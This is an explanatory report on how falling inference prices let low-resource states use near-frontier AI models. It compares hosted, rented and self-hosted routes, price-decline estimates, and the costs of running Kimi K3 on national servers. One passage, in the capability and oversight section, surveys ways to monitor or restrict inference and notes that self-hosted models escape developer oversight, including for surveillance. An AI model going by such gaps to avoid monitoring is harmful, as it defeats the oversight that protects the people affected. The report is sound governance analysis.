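# Cheap AI inference and the spread of near-frontier capability to low-resource states

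## What inference is and how a small state obtains it

Inference is running a trained AI model to produce answers or actions. Building one of the most capable models costs more than most governments could spend. Running a finished model costs far less, and the price of running a model of a given ability falls severalfold each year. A state with a small budget and few engineers can therefore use models it could not have built. How the state obtains inference determines what it can do with the model and who else can monitor or stop its use.

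### Training and inference

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, the weights, and a comparatively short program that calculates with them. In the first stage of training, developers collect and clean an enormous body of text, show it to the model piece by piece, and adjust the weights wherever the model predicts badly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators, the specialised chips (usually GPUs) that do a model's calculations. A shorter second stage teaches the model to follow instructions and reason through problems. The same report puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Less ambitious models cost less. *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI* gives an average of about $18 million for the final training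 run of a "notable" model between 2022 and 2025, though experiments and data generation can double the computing bill.

Inference starts from the finished weights. Software cuts the user's text into tokens, units of roughly three-quarters of an English word. The model runs these through its weights to compute a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Each token takes computation, which is why providers measure and price model use by the token.

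Suppose a health ministry wants an assistant for the nurses in its clinics. A nurse describes a feverish child in 60 words, or about 80 tokens. The ministry's software adds 1,500 words (2,000 tokens) from the national treatment guidelines, and the model answers in 300 words (400 tokens). This one question uses 2,480 tokens, most of them from the guidelines. If 1,000 clinics each ask 40 questions a day, the ministry needs about 99 million tokens daily.

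The ministry could also pay for better answers by having the model use more computation on each question, which is called inference scaling. Reasoning models do this by writing out intermediate steps before they answer. If those steps took 2,000 tokens per question, the ministry's daily total would rise to about 179 million tokens. The price of a token is therefore a poor guide to the price of a good answer. In *You cannot download a data centre*, Reda Sadki of the Geneva Learning Foundation, which trains health workers, advises health ministries to measure the cost per successful task instead (Sadki, 2026).

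The ministry does not have to train a model to do any of this. The developer pays for training once, however many clinics use the model. It can recover that cost from all its customers or, if it gives the weights away, from another business. This division of labour matters because so few countries do the training. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) counts 59 notable models produced by institutions in the United States in 2025, 35 by those in China and 13 by those in the rest of the world. The United States also held 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China held 15%.

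### Frontier models, open weights and low-resource states

A frontier model is one of the most capable models publicly available on a given date. A near-frontier model matches the best public model from no more than about a year earlier. Both labels are relative, so a model can lose them without getting worse. An assistant that handled clinic questions well last year still will. The ministry needs to know whether a model is good enough for its nurses, and it can't learn that from the model's distance to the frontier.

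A closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, runs only on servers that its developer chooses, and users reach it through an account. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1 or Meta's Llama 4. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) sets a stricter test of openness, which requires the developer to also supply the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input.

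Open-weight models are less open than open-source ones. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code, so the ministry can run and alter such a model but cannot rebuild it or check what it learned from. The ministry should also read the licence, because some developers restrict who may use the weights and how. The OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* describes openness as a spectrum that includes these restricted releases.

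A low-resource state is one that cannot pay for frontier training and is short of computing hardware, reliable power or specialist staff. *Compute North vs. Compute South* gives a rough map of the hardware, sorting countries by the accelerators that large cloud companies keep there. The "North" hosts chips fit for training, the "South" hosts chips more useful for inference, and a "Compute Desert" has neither. In 2025, Oxford researchers counted only 33 countries with any such chips, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Brazil was the only one in South America and South Africa the only one in Africa. The count covers public clouds, where any customer can rent a machine, so a country in the Compute Desert may still have accelerators in a university or a telephone company, though perhaps none that a health ministry can rent by the hour.

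A "low-resource language" is one with little machine-readable text for models to learn from. Low-resource states often have low-resource languages, but not always, and some rich states have them too. Iceland is a rich country with a small language, while Zambia is a poor one whose government works in English, though many patients in its clinics speak Bemba or Nyanja. The United Nations panel notes that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in low-resource languages than in English. A ministry that tests its assistant only in English may therefore miss errors that would hurt its patients, however it obtains the model.

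### Three routes to the same assistant

The ministry can pay for hosted access to a closed model, run an open-weight model on servers rented abroad, or run an open-weight model on its own machines. The nurse may not notice any difference, but the options differ in who holds the weights, who can read the questions, who can switch the assistant off and who buys the chips.

| | Hosted access to a closed model | Open-weight model on rented foreign servers | Self-hosting |
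|---|---|---|---|
| **Who holds the weights** | The developer, and any cloud company serving the model for it | The ministry, like anyone else who downloads them | The ministry, like anyone else who downloads them |
| **Who sees the requests** | The ministry and the provider | The ministry; the owner of the servers may be able to gain access | The ministry, unless someone breaks in |
| **Who can switch it off** | The provider or its government | The cloud company or a government with power over it, though the ministry can restart elsewhere | The ministry, or whoever controls its building and power supply |
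| **Who pays for the hardware** | The provider; the ministry pays by the token or by subscription | The cloud company; the ministry pays by the hour | The ministry, in advance |

Hosted access is the easiest option to start with. The ministry opens an account and writes a small program that sends each question to the provider's servers. It needs little else besides an internet connection and a way to pay. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "hosted access" only for use through an app and lists access by program separately. Here the term covers both, since the provider runs the model either way.) The ministry gets the strongest models on sale, and when the provider fixes a fault, every clinic gets the fix at once. But the provider can raise its prices, alter the model or retire it. Patients' details leave the country unless the ministry removes them first, and the ministry has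 to trust the provider's contract on what happens to them. The provider or its government can also withdraw access, which is called revocation. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

The ministry can download an open-weight model and run it on rented servers. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the cloud company owns and runs the data centre and the customer pays for each GPU-hour, with separate charges for storage and network traffic. The ministry pays for GPU-hours even when nobody is using the model, so if its clinics close at five, it has to shut machines down overnight or pay for idle ones. Some companies also offer open-weight models priced by the token, which saves the ministry from paying for idle machines or managing servers. However, the host then receives every question,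 just as the provider of a closed model would.

Renting the servers also means that the questions pass through machines under foreign control. Technical protections, such as Microsoft's option for customers to keep their encryption keys outside its cloud, have limits. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) notes that Microsoft and Amazon have promised to contest in court any order to suspend their services in Europe, which suggests that such an order could reach them. Unlike with hosted access, the ministry still has the weights if a cloud company cuts it off, and it can load them on to another company's machines, though the clinics lose the assistant for as long as the move takes.

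In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan, who works for the open-weight developer Reflection, compares using a closed model to renting and using an open one to owning. The comparison is fair for the model itself, but on this route the ministry owns only its copy of the model and rents the infrastructure that runs it. Sadki likewise tells ministers that a country can download a model but not a data centre, and that owning the hardware is out of reach for most developing countries.

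Self-hosting closes that gap for a state that can manage it. The ministry buys accelerators and installs them in its own server room or a national data centre. Patient records can then stay in the country, and the developer cannot revoke the model. The ministry also takes on all the work a provider used to do. It must find chips with enough memory. ESIIL's *LLM hosting data centers*, a University of Colorado teaching guide, explains that the memory must hold the model's weights, with more needed for long conversations. The ministry must also keep the chips powered and cool, and employ someone who can repair the system when it fails. If the developer discovers that the model gives bad advice on children's doses, the ministry has to hear about it and install the correction, or the clinics will go on using the old version.

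A state that hosts its own models still depends on foreigners. Kazakhstan waited a long time for its first supercomputer because of US export controls on Nvidia's chips, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. A foreign government can delay the delivery of machines, but it has much less power over them once they are running with the weights on their disks.

Vendors will also offer ministries something in between. Meinhardt and colleagues surveyed what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell to governments as "sovereign" AI. Some of it is an ordinary foreign cloud with extra controls over where data is stored. In other cases a local company operates the cloud. Nvidia sells complete, predesigned data centres, which it calls AI factories, and by June 2026 it had led or supported them in 25 countries. One is in Ecuador, which had no public-cloud accelerators in the Oxford count, and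 is run by a telecom operator, Telconet. If the health ministry ran its assistant on a national operator's machines, that operator would be the one able to see the questions and cut off the service, while the chips would still come from an American company. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that such packages often rearrange dependence without ending it, and the rows of the table are a decent way to find out where the dependence now lies.

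### Capability and oversight

Two questions follow. Who gains capability when the price of inference falls? And what oversight does each route leave?

Cheaper tokens help most where price was the obstacle. If the clinics have no steady electricity, or no one at the ministry can tell a good answer from a bad one, a lower price changes little. The United Nations panel similarly distinguishes access to AI from adoption, which takes skills, usable data and changes to the way people work. An army, a rebel group or a charity can also rent the same servers or download the same weights, and how much a lower price helps each of them depends on what it lacked before.

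Who can oversee the use of a model depends on how the state obtains inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that most existing rules on AI computing apply to training. Inference involves several parties: the developer who made the model, the deployer who runs it and the user who queries it. With hosted access, the developer is often also the deployer, or works closely with it, and can watch for misuse and close an account. When the ministry runs an open-weight model, the ministry is the deployer and the developer is no longer involved. The UN panel rates a developer's ability to curb misuse as "maximum but currently insufficient" for closed models and almost none for open-weight ones. A cloud company that rents servers to the ministry still knows its customer and can end the contract, but with self-hosting there is no such company.

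Ansari examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference. Fifteen are based on technology already in commercial use, but none was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. It is unclear how far this result applies to a low-resource state. Such a state has fewer engineers to defeat the controls, but Ansari's ratings rest on evidence from large commercial providers, and a ministry that runs models on its own machines does not use those providers.

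For the health ministry, much of the appeal is that no outsider observes how the model is used, which keeps patients' records in the country and the assistant beyond a foreign government's reach. An interior ministry could install the same model on the same kind of machine to sort through intercepted messages, and the developer would have no way of knowing.

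## How fast the price of a given capability falls

A ministry that cannot afford a model today may be able to afford one just as good in a year or two. The wait depends on how fast the fixed-capability price falls. This is the lowest price, on a given date, of using a model that reaches a given score on a given test. By the better estimates, it has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of using the very best models has risen.

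### Measuring the price of a score

Researchers measure how fast the price of a given capability falls by fixing a test score and finding the cheapest model that reaches it at each later date. The score might be the 33% that GPT-4 got on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. They then fit a straight line to the logarithm of the price over time, and its slope gives the factor by which the price falls each year. Price lists alone are a poor guide because a provider may keep its price and improve the model, or replace a cheap model with a better, more expensive one.

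Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, measured how fast the price of reaching a given score fell on six tests. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. A year later Claude 3 Haiku matched its score on a science test for $0.50, and in December 2024 Phi 4 beat that score for $0.12. The trend line fitted to these prices falls 40-fold a year. For other tests and score thresholds, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold.

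The top of that range deserves little weight. The steepest fall in Epoch AI's table is for matching GPT-4o's score on the same science questions, and its trend line is based on only four models released within seven months. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last. Its method also ignores how many tokens a model uses. A reasoning model that costs half as much per token but writes ten times as many tokens would count as a price cut, even though each answer would cost five times as much. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) acknowledges this weakness and adds that the older figures are unusually vulnerable to distortion by models that developers tuned to well-known tests.

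Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, dealt with the token problem by pricing the whole test. The group, based at MIT, collected the lowest token prices on offer between April 2024 and November 2025 from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models and tracks their prices. Epoch AI's records gave them the number of tokens each model had used on each test, and they multiplied the two. They then fitted this equation:

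log(cost of the test) = β0 + β1 · logit(score) + β2 · t

Here t is time, and logit(score) = ln(score / (1 − score)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. β2 measures how cost changes over time among models with the same score. The main results cover only the best-value models, those that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, because a budget-conscious buyer would pick one of these.

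| Yearly fall in cost at a given score (90% interval) | Best-value models | Best-value open-weight models | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPQA Diamond (science)** | 5.3 times (2.4–11.5) | 4.6 times (2.2–9.6) | 3.8 times (2.1–6.8) |
| **AIME (competition mathematics)** | 11.7 times (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 times (1.9–11.3) | 7.0 times (3.7–13.2) |
| **SWE-bench Verified (programming)** | 4.7 times (0.7–32.2) | Too few models | 1.6 times (0.4–6.9) |

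Gundlach and colleagues summarize this as a fall in price by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. The intervals are wide, and the one for programming includes no fall at all, because that estimate rests on 13 data points. Unfortunately, the programming test is the closest to the long, many-step work that people now give to AI agents.

The rate also depends on how good a model the buyer wants. The cost of reaching the highest scores on the science questions fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell by a factor of only 1.7. A ministry that needs a simple text classifier has probably already seen most of the price drop, but one waiting for a model close to last year's best can expect a much steeper fall.

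Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, sorted models by market tier instead of by score and found slower price declines. The price of a token halves every 1.10 years among economy models and every 1.55 years in the middle tier, so prices fall by factors of about 1.9 and 1.6 a year. Flagship prices show no clear trend. These figures are compatible with the MIT ones because the models within a tier keep improving. A customer who stays in the economy tier gets a better model as well as a lower price, and Du's half-lives measure only the fall in price.

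### What makes the price fall

Gundlach and colleagues attribute the fall in price to three causes: better hardware, better algorithms and stronger competition. They started with open-weight models, because hosts compete to serve them and should not be able to charge much more than their costs. On the science questions, the cost of using these models fell by a factor of 4.6 a year. Chips of a given performance got 30% cheaper each year, which accounts for a factor of 1.43. Dividing 4.6 by 1.43 leaves a factor of about 3.2 a year for algorithms, by which they mean every technical improvement outside the hardware. Across all best-value models, the price fell by a further factor of about 1.15 a year, which they attribute to competition.

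The threefold gain from algorithms also appears in the mathematics results. The competition factor is much less stable, since the same division gives about 2.5 for mathematics. Only a buyer who keeps switching to the best-value model gets the headline rate. When the sample includes every open-weight model, the cost on the science questions fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, less than cheaper chips alone would explain.

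Better chips are the steadiest cause of falling prices, but one of the smaller ones. At a decline of 30% a year, the hardware cost of a fixed amount of computation halves in about two years.

Mixture-of-experts models are divided mostly into many small networks, called experts, and a routing component picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about 1 trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them per token. Each weight in use requires one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes roughly 64 billion operations, compared with 2 trillion for a conventional "dense" model of the same size. Moonshot's larger K3 activates 16 of its 896 routed experts, according to SemiAnalysis's performance tracker. The design reduces computation but not memory, because the machine must still hold every expert. Gundlach and colleagues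 found that mixture-of-experts models were better value at middling and high scores, while dense models were still cheaper at the lowest. They caution that the mixture-of-experts models also tend to be newer, so the design may not account for all of their advantage.

**Quantisation.** Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits. Quantisation rounds the weights to fit into fewer bits, often four. At four bits, K2.6's trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes instead of 2,000, so the model fits on fewer chips. It also writes answers faster, because the chips spend much of that time fetching weights from memory. Rounding can make a model less accurate. Moonshot trained K3 with the four-bit format in place from the fine-tuning stage on, which allows the weights to adjust to the rounding.

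**Distillation.** Once a large model can solve a problem and write out its reasoning, developers can train a smaller model to imitate its solutions and give similar answers with a fraction of the computation. Epoch AI notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so some of the measured fall in price may apply only to benchmark performance. The health ministry could find that a distilled model matches last year's leading model on exam questions but does worse on a nurse's hurried description of a sick child.

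**Batching.** To write each token, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory. One reading produces a single token for one user, or a hundred tokens if the chips serve a hundred users together. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives an idealised calculation for K2.6 on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips, with requests of 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. A batch of B requests takes about 869 + 0.5B milliseconds, up to around 870 users, where the chips reach their maximum calculating speed and larger batches bring no further gain. Each request therefore takes 9.2 milliseconds of the rack's time in a batch of 100, and 1.5 milliseconds in a batch of 870.

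A small country cannot easily fill such a batch. If the thousand clinics send their 40,000 questions over an eight-hour day, and each 400-token answer is generated at 35 tokens per second, only about 16 nurses are waiting for an answer at any moment. A provider with customers on every continent can combine those 16 requests with hundreds of others and spread the cost among them. A ministry that runs its own machines can't do this, so its inference will cost more than the falling prices on international markets suggest.

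Providers also use speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large one checks them all in one pass. This raises a rack's overall output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. Developers have also trained models to reason in fewer words.

Competition can also lead providers to cut prices by accepting smaller margins. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* describes several such cuts in the summer of 2026. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model, by 80%, from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens, and that of its mid-tier Terra by 20%, from $2.50 to $2. Google halved the price of Gemini 3.6 Flash to $0.75 within weeks of its launch. In August, Anthropic cancelled an increase it had announced for September, which would have raised the price of Claude Sonnet 5 from $2 to $3. OpenAI kept its flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, at $5,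 so Sol went from 5 times the price of Luna to 25 times.

Customers' bills reflect these cuts. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that American businesses on the spending platform Ramp paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March and $0.68 by September, a fall of 41%. Part of the fall came from customers moving to simpler models, so the figure overstates how much the price of any given capability fell.

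Price cuts of this kind are less dependable than technical progress. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's gross margin on its GPT models is about half the price. If so, competition could halve those prices, but only once. Some cuts are also temporary. Google's $0.75 is an introductory rate that doubles on January 1, 2027, so a ministry that uses it to budget for next year will set aside too little.

### How long a buyer has to wait

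If the price of a capability starts at P0 and falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it is

P(t) = P0 / r^t

A buyer with a budget of B can afford it once P(t) has fallen to B. Solving for t gives the waiting time:

t = ln(P0/B) / ln r

Epoch AI imagines that the first AI able to rebuild the web interface for a complex economic model can do it only for $50,000. Suppose a planning ministry can spend $1,000 on the task. The price has to fall 50-fold, which takes ln 50 / ln r years if it falls by a factor of r each year. The ministry waits 3.9 / 2.3, or about 1.7 years, at r = 10, and 3.9 / 1.6, or about 2.4 years, at r = 5. Across the MIT interval for science questions, 2.4 to 11.5, the wait ranges from 4.4 years down to 1.6.

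The wait for a given capability depends on the logarithm of the budget, so a ministry with $100 instead of $1,000 waits only one more year at r = 10 and 1.4 more at r = 5. This short delay is the main reason to think that cheap inference will spread capability to low-resource states, provided prices fall steadily.

But the formula only works while r stays constant, and Epoch AI gives a reason why it might not. There is probably a size below which a model is too small for general agentic work, however well its developers distil it, and prices would fall more slowly as models approached that size. The formula also covers only the cost of inference, and the cost of having an engineer check the finished interface does not fall tenfold each year.

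### Why the bill at the frontier can rise

For buyers who always want the best model, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as tokens got cheaper. In their example, if tokens become 10 times cheaper but the next small gain in score takes 100 times as much inference, reaching the new top score costs 10 times more than reaching the last one. In one extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

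This inference scaling accounts for a good part of the recent progress on some tests. Roughly half of the measured improvement on the science questions was associated with higher spending on inference, but the link was much weaker in mathematics and programming. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting tasks right, helped more in those two areas without directly raising the cost of each answer.

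Agents raise the bill further. A chatbot answers once, while an agent may read a hundred files, run a program, study the error and try again, using tokens at every step. Epoch AI reports that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 23 million each per day. At that rate, four Meta employees use about as many tokens as the ministry's thousand clinics. Apple reportedly allows some of its software engineers $300 worth of tokens a day. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was recently doubling about every month. Long inputs also make agents expensive to serve. In Epoch AI's idealised model, adding users to a batch stops saving money at about 870 users when requests are 8,000 tokens long, and at about 130 when they are 25,000 tokens long.

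A shortage of computing capacity may add to this. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to serve a model like K2.6 was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens was growing about tenfold. It therefore expected tokens from large models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller models. The demand figure comes from rough proxies, such as Google's token counts, and Epoch AI called its estimates highly uncertain.

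The forecast proved only partly right. Users did shift away from frontier models, whose share of usage on Ramp fell from 53% to 45% between early August and September, according to Roytburg. Yet the average price that businesses paid kept falling, and OpenAI held its flagship's price steady. Supply may also have grown faster than Epoch AI had assumed. By November, it found that capacity for agentic work had risen 4.6 times in a year, against 2.6 times for raw computing power. So far, providers seem to have handled shortages partly by rationing. Anthropic, for example, reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours. For a ministry abroad, a quota can be worse than a price rise, because spending more will not get its clinics answers when they need them.

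### Ord's lasting burden and Epoch's reply

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that frontier inference will remain expensive. By Epoch AI's account of his argument, reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model to make good use of longer outputs, with more reasoning and more calls to other software. Users benefit from this training only if they pay for the longer outputs each time, and unlike the cost of training, that cost can't be spread over more customers.

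Ord also argues that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to improve capability. His evidence is two charts of scores on a mathematics contest, which OpenAI published with its o1 model in 2024. With 100 times more inference, the score rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times more reinforcement learning, it rose only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as much. Matching the full gain from inference would therefore take two 100-fold increases in reinforcement learning, or 10,000 times more training. If developers soon can't afford to scale up training further, they will have to rely on inference scaling, and progress will be slower and more expensive for everyone who uses it.

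Epoch AI accepts that new, harder tasks often need many steps and that the first users will pay heavily for them, but disputes that the cost stays high. Ord's analysis of costs covered only models that were the best available at their release, so it could not show how cheap the same ability later became. Epoch AI's counterexample comes from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, but the total cost was still about three times lower after eight months, equivalent to a roughly fivefold fall per year.

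Epoch AI replies that the 10,000-fold figure for training is based on very little evidence. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the charts' horizontal axes, and Ord estimated the slopes from a handful of points, though comparisons between later models gave broadly similar results. In other, much smaller-scale experiments, a better training algorithm more than doubled the slope.

The dispute over training matters less to a low-resource state, which buys models that others have trained. On inference, Epoch AI's argument is stronger where the task stays the same. Diagnosing malaria will be no harder in 2028 than it is now, so the clinics can wait for the price to fall. Ord's worry is more relevant where the required standard keeps rising. A government that has to defend its networks against attackers with the newest models needs new capability every year and has to pay the launch price each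 time.

A rough calculation shows that a country can get better AI every year for the same money and still fall steadily further behind the frontier. If the launch cost of frontier performance is multiplied by g each year, and each capability gets r times cheaper every year after its launch, then the launch date of the newest capability a fixed budget can buy advances by ln r / (ln g + ln r) years per year. With g = 3 and r = 10, that is about eight months, so the buyer falls about four months further behind each year. With g = 18 and r = 5, the buyer falls nearly eight months further behind each year. The values of g and r come from benchmark runs and may not carry over to a ministry's work.

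### Moonshot's price rise

Open weights do not guarantee a low price. Moonshot's K2.5 cost $0.60 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, according to *Kimi K2.6 Pricing* (Super Jarvis, 2026). Kimi's own price pages list K2.6 at $0.95 and $4, and the stronger K3, released in July 2026, at $3 and $15. In October, Moonshot replaced K3 as its flagship with the cheaper K3.1 Pro, at $2 and $10, according to *Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (Solvimon, 2026).

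The last column below shows what the clinics' 40,000 daily questions would cost at these prices, with 2,080 tokens of input, 400 of answer and 2,000 of reasoning for each question. It assumes that Moonshot bills reasoning as output, as providers normally do.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | The clinics' daily bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kimi K2.5** | $0.60 | $3 | $338 |
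| **Kimi K2.6** | $0.95 | $4 | $463 |
| **Kimi K3** | $3 | $15 | $1,690 |
| **Kimi K3.1 Pro** | $2 | $10 | $1,126 |

This increase is consistent with the fall in fixed-capability prices, because K3 is a better model than K2.6 and, at 2.8 trillion weights, nearly three times as large. The increase affects customers who follow a developer's flagship from one version to the next. Moonshot charges a tenth of the usual price for input that it has recently processed (Kimi, 2026), which would help if every question began with the same pages of guidelines. But that would save the ministry at most $216 a day on K3, since most of its bill is for output. Moonshot also sells K3 and K3.1 Pro at 60% of the standard price for work that can wait, which suits translating the ministry's archives better than answering a nurse with a patient in the room.

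Competition between hosts did little to lower K3's price at first. The programmer Willison (2026) found seven providers offering it in late July, most at Moonshot's own prices of $3 and $15. The licence obliges some commercial users to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, which may have discouraged undercutting. The licence also weakens the assumption that hosts sell open-weight models at close to cost, on which the MIT estimate of algorithmic progress depends.

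Providers are meanwhile retiring older, cheaper models. Kimi's *Model Pricing* states that Moonshot closed the K2 series to new customers on October 31, 2026 and plans to retire it by the end of December. The price of an old capability can rise when a cheap seller stops offering it. Gundlach and colleagues found such increases in their data but excluded them because they judged them uninformative about technical progress. A ministry that had built its assistant on K2.6 would still face the higher price and have to run the weights elsewhere.

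## What it costs to run a near-frontier model on national hardware

A government that does not want to depend on a seller's prices can download a model's weights for free and run them on its own machines, but the machines are expensive. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came close to the best closed models when it appeared in July 2026, needs a server that costs more than half a million dollars.

A government with 10,000 officials who each make 20 requests a day would need roughly three such servers and a spare, assuming each request has 5,000 tokens of input (say, a letter and the relevant rules) and 500 tokens of output. Owning the servers can cost less than paying Moonshot, but only if the officials use them heavily and hosted prices don't fall much for years.

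### Fitting Kimi K3 into memory

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and Moonshot stores most of them in 4 bits, or half a byte, each. At that size, all the weights would take up 1.4 terabytes. Hyperstack, a company that rents out GPUs, measured the released files at 1,561 gigabytes. Each group of 32 weights shares a one-byte scaling factor, and these factors account for about half of the difference. The rest comes from parts of the model that Moonshot did not round to 4 bits. According to SemiAnalysis, these include the attention layers, which relate each token to the ones before it.

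Nvidia's B300 accelerator has 288 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 2,304 gigabytes, about 743 more than Kimi K3 needs. (NVIDIA's product page gives the total as 2.1 terabytes, which would leave about 540.) Eight of the older B200s have 1,536 gigabytes, which is 25 too few, according to Spheron, another GPU rental company. A state that had bought an eight-B200 server for Kimi K2.6 would therefore have to buy a second one to run K3.

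The server needs the spare memory because the model stores data for every token in the conversations it is processing. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that a B300 server could hold this data for 3.25 million tokens. When the users were coding agents with a median input of 142,000 tokens, the server could handle about eight conversations at once before it began discarding data it would need again. By token count alone, the same memory would hold about 590 of the officials' requests. The true number would be lower because K3 also stores a fixed amount of data for every request.

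K3 uses only about 104 billion of its weights, or 3.7%, for each token. As with other mixture-of-experts models, this saves computation but not memory, because nobody can predict which 16 of a layer's 896 experts the next token will need. On a busy server generating tokens for a hundred users at once, each step uses about five in six of a layer's experts if tokens are routed evenly across them.

The government could keep the weights in ordinary computer memory, which is much cheaper. Featherless, which hosts open-weight models, calculates that K3 would then generate at most 11 tokens a second, because the machine has to fetch about 52 gigabytes of weights for each token. At that speed, a machine answering one request at a time would take 105 days to generate one day's answers for the 10,000 officials.

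Moonshot recommends running K3 on 64 or more accelerators, but this is for heavy use, and Bunea warns in *Kimi K3* (2026) against reading it as a minimum. The developers of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, run K3 on eight B300s, though *Kimi K3 Is Here* (vLLM, 2026) reports that it barely fits and that most production deployments use several servers.

Using 64 accelerators instead of eight allows larger batches. With eight, each accelerator holds 112 of a layer's experts and about 195 gigabytes of weights. With 64, each holds 14 experts and about 24 gigabytes, which leaves far more memory free for conversations. The system can then serve more users at once, and each expert processes more tokens every time an accelerator reads that expert's weights. But tokens have to travel between accelerators to reach their experts at each layer, which requires very fast links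 among all 64.

SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* reports that each accelerator processed 8,047 tokens a second in a linked rack of 72, against 6,083 in B300 servers. A state that can only afford eight accelerators at a time therefore gets about a quarter less output from each than it would in a rack, but it can still run K3.

### Buying and running the servers

In mid-2026, the American server builder Colfax listed an eight-B300 machine at $515,809, and AVADirect's *Supermicro GPU SuperServer AS -8126GS-NB3RT-01-G2* listed one at $551,319. Servermall's *NVIDIA B300 GPU Servers* gives a European price of €728,657 before tax. A low-resource state may well pay more than the American price after shipping and import duties. Older accelerators would not save it money, because K3 needs two eight-H200 servers, which Featherless puts at about $370,000 each.

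Assuming each $530,000 server lasts four years, the hardware costs $132,500 per server per year. That lifespan may be optimistic, given how quickly new accelerators arrive.

NVIDIA's guide to its eight-B300 server lists a power draw of 14.5 kilowatts, nearly all of which turns into heat. Intake air must be between 10 and 30 °C. Ordinary afternoons in much of the tropics are hotter than that, so the server room needs reliable air conditioning as well as power. Running at full draw all year, one server uses about 127,000 kilowatt-hours. If cooling and electrical losses add 50% and power costs $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, the yearly electricity bill is about $28,600. Diesel generators might triple that bill, but it would still be less than the cost of the hardware.

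The government also needs a spare server, because K3 can't run on the remaining seven accelerators if one fails, and a replacement part may take weeks to arrive. The calculation assumes five staff at $40,000 each, but their pay is the hardest item to estimate, since anyone who can keep such a system running can also find work abroad.

The number of servers depends on the load. If the officials send their 200,000 requests over an eight-hour day, about seven arrive every second, and the system must process 38,200 input and output tokens per second.

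SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* reports 6,083 tokens a second per accelerator, at a cost of $0.10 per million tokens. At that rate, a single server would handle about 48,700 tokens a second. Government office work would probably run slower, because the benchmark replayed the work of programming agents, which resend the same long input repeatedly, and a server can skip most of the work on text it has just processed. When an official sends in a new letter, the server has to process 5,000 new tokens and generate relatively many in reply.

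The vLLM developers report more than 2,000 tokens a second per accelerator at their highest-throughput settings, using racks of a related Nvidia chip. If that figure counts both input and output, the officials need 19 accelerators, or three servers. In a test by Lambda, a cloud company, eight B200s processed 7,046 tokens a second with the smaller K2.6. At that rate, the officials would need five or six servers, but Lambda sent only 32 requests at a time, and a server handling more at once would process more tokens a second. Three working servers and one spare is a plausible plan, but a government should test K3 on its own documents before ordering anything.

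| Yearly cost | Four servers | Two servers |
|---|---|---|
| **Hardware, over four years** | $530,000 | $265,000 |
| **Electricity and cooling** | $114,000 | $57,000 |
| **Five staff** | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| **Total** | $844,000 | $522,000 |

### When owning is cheaper

A government saves money by owning its servers when

H + E + S < p × V

where H, E and S are the yearly costs of hardware, electricity and staff, p is the hosted price of a request and V is the number of requests a year.

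At K3's list price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, each of the officials' requests costs 1.5 cents for input and 0.75 cents for output. Their 200,000 requests a day would cost $4,500, or $1,125,000 over 250 working days. The four servers cost $844,000 a year, so the government saves about $281,000 a year by owning them.

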